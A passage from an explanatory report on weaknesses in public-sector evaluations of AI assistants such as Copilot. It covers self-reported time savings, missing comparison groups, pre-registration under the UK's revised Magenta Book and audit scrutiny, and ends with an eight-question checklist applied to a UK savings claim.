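The Department for Work and Pensions listed its study's main flaws near the front, including that licences went to whoever asked first and that survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read. The evaluators signed the report with their names and job titles. They also publicly criticised the Government Digital Service and the Department for Business and Trade for relying on self-reports without a formal comparison group.

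Australia's Digital Transformation Agency acknowledged that its Copilot results relied on participants' own assessments, and tried to make up for this by comparing the results with other evaluations and outside research. That works if the other studies timed the work or used comparison groups. If they also asked users to estimate their savings, agreement between the studies may only mean that users in all of them made the same mistake.

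A harder objection is that readers see only the evaluations that agencies choose to publish. Other departments may have tested an assistant, found no effect and never released the report. Two candid publications are not enough to show how common that is.

### Registration and outside audit

Pre-registration deals with that objection. Before collecting data, the evaluators publish a plan stating which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them. Anyone can then see if the results never appear, and readers of published results can check that the headline is the outcome the evaluators chose in advance.

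The second check matters because pilots measure many things. The diaries at the Department for Business and Trade covered 16 categories of task. Suppose an agency tested a useless tool on 16 tasks, with a 5% chance of a false finding on each. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. An agency that chose its headline result after seeing the data could then report that finding.

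The UK government now expects more openness of this kind. It revised the *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, in May 2026. According to the *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), departments should be transparent by default and pre-register studies where proportionate, for example in the government's Evaluation Registry. A new annex covers open research practices. Evaluators who use AI in their own work should acknowledge it and explain the risks.

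The word "proportionate" gives the department a good deal of discretion. A trial of 20,000 licences should clearly qualify for registration, but an official in a hurry could argue that a quick survey does not, even if its result later supports a national savings claim. Registration also cannot fix a weak measure such as users' guesses, because announcing a measure in advance does not make it more accurate.

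The new edition also distinguishes benefits management, which defines the gains a project should bring and tracks whether they arrive, from evaluation, which tests whether the project caused them. A benefits manager in the Copilot trial could record a saving of 26 minutes a day as delivered. An evaluator would have to estimate how much of that time would have been saved without Copilot, and a budget decision needs that estimate.

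The guidance states that evaluation serves both learning and accountability, and that balancing the two can be difficult. A team that wants to learn has good reason to look for tasks where the tool fails, but its managers have a reason to avoid looking if the findings will also go before a parliamentary committee. One way around this is to run early pilots for learning, with no savings target, and then register a separate evaluation before the main purchase.

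Bodies outside the agency can also demand evidence. The Magenta Book tells departments to expect scrutiny from the National Audit Office, the Public Accounts Committee and select committees. So far, outside bodies have often asked about things other than hours saved. FedTech cites a GAO report that found 126 active uses of AI at the US tax agency and warned that staff cuts had removed 63 employees who worked on AI. Those findings bear on whether the agency can keep its tools running, but not on whether the tools have reduced its work. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee asked the UK government about the costs it had allowed for, which would affect the net saving but not the minutes saved.

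Auditors can check savings when the records exist, as they did for the £4.4 billion that the UK government reported for 2021–22. For an AI tool, they could compare overtime, supplier invoices and case records, which outside researchers seldom see together. But if they arrive two years after launch, they cannot recover a baseline that nobody recorded, or find a comparison group once every office has the software.

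### A checklist for a published claim

Eight questions are enough to find most of the problems in this chain. The table applies them to the UK press release's claim that Copilot's savings were equivalent to giving a year back to 1,130 people.

| Question | The claim of 1,130 people's time |
|---|---|
| Baseline: did the agency measure the work before the AI arrived? | No, it surveyed users once, towards the end |
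| Comparison group: did similar people without the tool provide the same data? | No |
| Logged time: do clocks or case records support the minutes? | No, the software logged who used Copilot, and users estimated the time |
| Response rate: how many replied, and does the claim go beyond them? | 36% replied, and the claim applies their average to everyone |
| Output and quality: did the service deliver as much, with no more errors? | Only users' opinions of their own work |
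| Contractor costs: does the claim count suppliers, licences and support? | No costs appear in the press release |
| Who paid: does anyone involved gain from a good result? | The Government Digital Service ran the trial and houses the government's AI adoption unit; the supplier's chief executive endorsed the result |
| Data released: could an outsider redo the sum? | Only from published averages and charts; the answers are in a central database |

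For a claim about staffing, the most important of these questions are whether the assessment has a comparison group and whether it measures output. A high response rate cannot make up for lacking them. The need for an output measure is easy to underrate. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers who use AI tools write much more code without a matching increase in new software releases. An agency could likewise draft far more briefings without deciding more cases.

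The trial supports only the claim that about 7,000 officials who answered a survey believed Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That is a good reason to run a proper test in the offices that reported the largest savings, but it is not a basis for planning how many people to employ. Some of the missing evidence would have been easy to collect. The Department for Work and Pensions got a comparison group by inviting 9,300 colleagues without licences to fill in a survey. If all 12 organisations in the trial had done this, and had also sent out the same questions in September before anyone had the software, two more questionnaires would have given the government a baseline and a comparison group.
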